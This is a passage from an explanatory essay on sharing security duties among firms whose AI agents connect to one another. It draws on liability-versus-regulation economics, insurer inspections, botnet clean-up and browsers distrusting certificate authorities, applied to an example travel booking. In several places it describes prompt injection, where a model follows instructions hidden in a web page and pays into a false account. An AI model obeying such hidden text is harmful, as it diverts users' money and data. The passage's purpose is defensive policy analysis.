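| One weak firm with high costs | Shared tools, payment tied to effort, or exclusion | Partners pay, but thefts still start at the same firm |
| Untraceable harm | Rules that an inspector checks in advance; tamper-evident logs | Firms pass inspections while unexplained losses continue |
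| Insolvent firms | Rules checked in advance; compulsory insurance; a solvent partner that answers for them | Victims win claims but collect nothing; careless firms reopen under new names |
| Correlated losses | Separate suppliers and credentials; stricter duties for a shared supplier | Many firms suffer losses in the same week; insurers exclude the shared cause |

These signs can also reveal a wrong diagnosis. If the payments developer promised to invest once its partners did, and then broke its promise, the problem was probably an external cost, and more promises won't help.

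One firm can have several of these problems. The maker of the fare-search tool passes most of its losses on to others, may be impossible to identify, and may have no money. Liability would make the maker bear those losses only if it could be identified and could pay, so someone else has to be responsible for the tool.

### Rules in advance and liability afterwards

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explains why rules alone or lawsuits alone are usually not enough. In the model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the range of possible harm across all firms, so it must set one standard that doesn't suit them all.

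Under liability, each firm uses its own knowledge, but the threat is weaker if it may escape a lawsuit or can't pay in full. The firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, q the chance that a victim sues, h the harm and y the firm's assets.

Suppose two developers, one safer than the other, cause losses only to others. A basic review of tool updates costs $20,000 a year and a full review costs $60,000. At the safer developer, the basic review prevents $30,000 in losses and the full review prevents $40,000. At the riskier one, the basic review prevents $100,000 and the full review prevents $200,000. The regulator can't tell the two developers apart, and victims recover half of their losses on average.

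| Rule | Safer developer's review | Riskier developer's review | Net saving to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | None | Full | $140,000 |
| Basic review compulsory | Basic | Basic | $90,000 |
| Full review compulsory | Full | Full | $120,000 |
| Basic review compulsory, plus liability | Basic | Full | $150,000 |

The combination works because the rule makes the safer developer do a basic review and the threat of lawsuits makes the riskier one go further. If victims recovered only a quarter of their losses, the riskier developer would also do only the basic review, and the regulator would do better to require a full review from both.

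Shavell's own example has the same pattern. With no liability, the best standard makes every party spend $86.12 on care. The standard falls to $70 if each party has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, because liability would then lead most parties to spend more than that. It is $76 with $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, it returns to $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

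The combination also depends on courts treating the rule as a minimum. If a basic review made developers immune from lawsuits, the riskier developer would do nothing more, and the saving in the table would fall from $150,000 to $90,000. Shavell notes that meeting a regulation doesn't generally protect a firm from liability. Developers that want immunity in return for following a standard are asking for a large concession.

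In an extension of the model, only the regulator knows about a danger that all the firms share, and the best standard rises as that danger grows. An agency that collects incident reports from hundreds of developers may be the first to learn that thieves are stealing a certain kind of token. But each developer knows better than the agency what its own agents can reach. Rules are therefore best suited to weaknesses that many developers share, and liability to the risks particular to each developer.

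The choice between liability and regulation also depends on what each costs to run. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists this as one of four deciding factors, along with knowledge of the risks, ability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit. Liability costs little until someone suffers a loss, but regulators must pay inspectors every year, even to check servers that hold nothing valuable.

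### Adding insurers and inspectors

In 2002, Kunreuther, Heal and the economist Peter Orszag proposed a way to make inspection cheaper. They were responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and were thinking mainly of airlines. They doubted that insurance or liability would be enough, because it is hard to establish whose carelessness caused a disaster. After the Lockerbie bombing, investigators needed considerable forensic work to identify the bag that had held the bomb.

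Under one proposal, the government sets a security standard and insurers hire outside inspectors to check firms against it. A firm that passes pays a lower premium and has evidence that it complies, so the regulator can concentrate on the rest. If a regulator can audit 100 of 1,000 developers a year, each has a 10% chance of an audit. If 800 choose private inspection, the chance for the other 200 rises to 50%.

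The travel developer saves a net $20,000 a year by going without its control. If it would lose its connections to partners when caught, a 10% chance of an audit deters it only if those connections are worth more than $200,000 a year. At a 50% chance, the threshold falls to $40,000.

Officials in Delaware and Pennsylvania had tried the approach with insurers and chemical plants. Kunreuther, Heal and Orszag called the results encouraging but gave no figures. For linked agents, the standard would also have to require inspectors to check for harm to the policyholder's partners, since the insurer may have no reason to care about that harm.

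They also suggested that the airlines' trade association could forbid its members to accept transferred bags from any airline that ignored its security rules. Unlike a rule that covered only members' own security, this would put pressure on airlines outside the association. They thought firms would agree to such a ban only under public pressure or the threat of something more drastic.

### Who can do what

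The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls agent security a shared responsibility. The forum is an industry body for the largest AI developers, so it has an interest in spreading the duty beyond them. The paper asks model developers to defend against prompt injection, and the firms that deploy agents to limit access, monitor behaviour and keep logs. Users decide what to let an agent do. The paper also lists tool providers, but it describes them without assigning them a specific task. It does not list registries or protocol stewards (the bodies that maintain the protocol specifications), although it mentions that some developers send users to directories of vetted tools.

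The forum's principle that guidance should match what each party controls is sensible, but it doesn't show whether each party will do its share. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines this for one model provider and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that use the provider's model in a chatbot. The provider invests in safety training that helps every customer, then negotiates a fee with each. Each customer can add training that helps only itself. Only the customers pay for accidents, so the provider gains from safety only through higher fees.

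Suppose four customers each want ten units of safety for their chatbots. The provider's training costs $1,000 a unit, but it fits each customer's needs imperfectly, so each customer gets only the square root of the number of units the provider does. A customer's own training costs $4,000 a unit. The cheapest plan is for the provider to do 64 units, which gives each customer eight, and for each customer to add two. But if the provider receives only half of what its customers save, it does 16 units, which gives each customer four, and each has to add six. The provider then spends $48,000 less and the customers spend $64,000 more, so the same level of safety costs $16,000 more in total.

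A provider's shortfall is more serious when customers can't make up for it. A travel agency can train a chatbot on its own cancellation policy, but it probably can't do much about a model that follows instructions hidden in a web page.

Tsoy also finds that competition generally leads customers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer product takes business from rivals. This is consistent with underinvestment in links, because Tsoy's main measures of welfare leave out direct harm to consumers from accidents, and the model covers errors that more training can reduce, not attackers who adapt. In the model, minimum standards for the provider or its customers never lower total safety, though strict ones may drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by other researchers, weak rules could backfire, so Tsoy's result on minimum standards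 may depend on the model's assumptions.

Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, predict that if the law puts the whole duty on the firms deploying agents, those firms will adopt agents cautiously and unevenly. If platforms bear it all, they may severely restrict what agents can do. If nobody knows who is responsible, firms may put off using agents and victims may go uncompensated. In a survey Tang and Saadé cite, 98% of organisations planned to use more agents even though 96% of technology staff thought them a growing security risk, so the delay looks doubtful and uncompensated victims seem the more likely result.

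Dividing the duty by task makes more sense. The model provider can train a model to resist prompt injection once for all its customers. The tool maker knows its code best but may be anonymous or have no money, so the firm that deploys the tool should be responsible for it to partners and customers. That firm chose the tool, decided what it could access, and is usually easy to find. A registry can record every version and withdraw a bad one with less work than if thousands of users each had to check for themselves. A protocol steward can make the safe setting the default, but it doesn't see how developers use the protocol, so making it pay for their mistakes would be a poor choice.

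Registries and stewards earn little or nothing from each tool. Heavy liability might force them to close, so narrow duties with some outside funding would be more realistic.

### Internet providers and infected computers

A botnet is a group of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. An infected computer often keeps working, so its owner has little reason to clean it, even though it sends spam to strangers. Only the owner's internet provider can link the computer's address to a customer, and it can also cut off the connection.

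Joint action by internet providers may be feasible even though there are thousands of them, because infected machines are concentrated in relatively few networks. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) analysed messages sent from 2005 to 2008 to an internet domain set up only to attract spam. The messages came from about 138 million addresses. Ten providers accounted for around 30% of the addresses and 50 providers for more than half, while the next 150 added only eight percentage points. Providers of similar size often differed a hundredfold in their number of infected machines, so they seem to have had considerable freedom to do better.

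*Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues, 2011) simulated the internet's separate networks and found that action by the largest 0.2% of them did more good than action by 30% chosen at random. But a provider that contacts its customers has to pay to handle their calls for help, while most of the benefit goes to others. One medium-sized provider spent 1% to 2% of its revenue on security-related calls. Providers in the Netherlands and Australia agreed to act together, partly because each feared that acting alone would drive customers to a provider that didn't bother them.

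The method of clean-up also affects how many infections are removed. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied 220 customers of one European provider whose cameras, routers or similar devices had caught the Mirai malware. The provider emailed some customers and quarantined others, so that they could reach little except a page explaining the problem. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers' infections were gone, while email alone had no observable effect. Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared without any warning, probably because Mirai doesn't stay on a device permanently, so quarantine added about 18 to 34 percentage points.

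Customers needed little pressure to clean up their infections. In a related study by Çetin, Altena and colleagues, many quarantined customers could restore their own connection just by filling in a form, yet 71% of those who did had cleaned up the infection during their first quarantine.

National campaigns have a worse record. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten's *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) tracked Conficker, a botnet that defenders had disabled in 2009. Nearly a million machines were still infected about six years later, and countries with national clean-up centres had done no better than others. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed the data to internet providers, but the providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Ignoring it would have been a mistake, because about 15% of the addresses in a newer and more serious botnet also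 appeared in Conficker's.

A registry that discovers a malicious tool is in a similar position to these providers. Emailing everyone who installed the tool may achieve little, so the registry should be able to tell agents' software to stop running that version until the user has dealt with the problem. Someone also has to require the registry to act, because sending providers information about Conficker produced no visible result. Whether a few firms could protect most users depends on how concentrated the use of agents is, which researchers have yet to measure as van Eeten and colleagues did for spam.

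### Browsers and certificate authorities

Browser makers have used a harsher penalty. Each browser has a list of certificate authorities, the organisations it trusts to issue HTTPS certificates, and traditionally any authority on the list could vouch for any site. A bank that chose the most careful authority was therefore still exposed if any other authority was careless. If 100 authorities each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be 63%.

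In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar created more than 500 false certificates, and someone used one of them, for Google's websites, to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks earlier but hadn't told the browser makers. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it was bankrupt within a month. The removal also forced Dutch government websites that relied on DigiNotar to replace their certificates in a hurry.

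Browser makers have since found a gentler method. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large American authority, because of repeated compliance failures. Certificates that Entrust issued before a cut-off date later that year would keep working until they expired, so its customers had time to switch to another authority. In 2025, Google did the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

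Google didn't have to wait for a theft, find a victim or put a value on the harm. The penalty would have worked equally well on a certificate authority with no assets. The public logs that now record authorities' certificates also helped, because outsiders can find mistakes in them. The makers of popular assistants could treat registries and tool publishers the same way if registries kept a public record of every version.

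### When the gatekeeper is also a competitor

A firm that decides who may connect can use security as an excuse to exclude rivals. Suppose the assistant's developer launches its own travel agent. Dropping the existing travel developer would save it $20,000 a year in losses and might also bring it $200,000 in bookings, so it would want to drop even a careful rival. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for similar favouritism towards its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

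A gatekeeper may also hold itself to a lower standard than it sets for others. In the four-developer example, if the assistant's developer makes the other three buy the $60,000 control but doesn't buy it, its own yearly cost is $40,000 instead of $60,000. The other three then each bear a yearly cost of $80,000 instead of $60,000, but they may accept this because they need the assistant's customers.

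The Entrust case suggests some protection against both problems. Google issues certificates itself, so it had a possible conflict of interest when it decided to stop trusting new Entrust certificates. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and sells no certificates, made the same decision. The record of Entrust's failures was also public, so anyone could check the reasons for these decisions. Assistant makers should likewise publish their criteria, have an outsider apply the same tests to their own products, and give a partner notice and a chance to appeal unless an attack is under way. Users who have seen a clear warning should still be able to connect a tool that the gatekeeper has refused.

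### A package for the Lisbon booking

The payments developer should start with the cheapest safeguard, which is to check who owns an account before paying into it. This check works no matter where a false account number came from. Ordinary software should do it, because hidden text can't make that software ignore a mismatch.

The assistant's developer should then make proper review of tool updates a condition of connecting. Suppose checking compliance costs each firm $5,000 a year. If all four comply, including the assistant's developer, each pays $65,000 a year instead of $100,000. An insurer or regulator should choose the inspector for the assistant's developer, because the developer's partners depend on it too much to be strict.

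The contracts should make the travel developer responsible for every tool it installs, whoever wrote it. They should also include a liability shift for unverified account details, like the one for chip cards. The travel developer should carry enough insurance to cover a $1 million diversion, but pay enough of each loss itself to stay careful. The registry should keep every version of the fare-search tool and be able to suspend any version quickly.

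Contracts between the four firms do not protect outsiders who write to the customer. The mail agent is especially dangerous because it combines access to private data, text from strangers and the ability to send messages. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a proposal that no agent should have all three. For this booking, the mail agent only needs to send one itinerary to one colleague, so its developer could give the assistant permission for that and nothing else. Outsiders would still need a legal minimum standard and a right to be told about breaches, because they did not choose any of the firms.

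Giving each agent its own token would limit the damage from a theft, but all four agents may still run on the same model. The four firms can't fix a fault in that model, so its provider needs a separate duty to test it and warn customers quickly.

After a year, an assessor should compare the losses each firm has caused its partners with those from before the change. If every firm has passed its inspections but these losses haven't fallen, the inspections are probably checking paperwork, and the money would be better spent on testing the agents directly. If the three specialist firms are causing fewer losses but losses still often start at the assistant, the gatekeeper has held itself to too low a standard.
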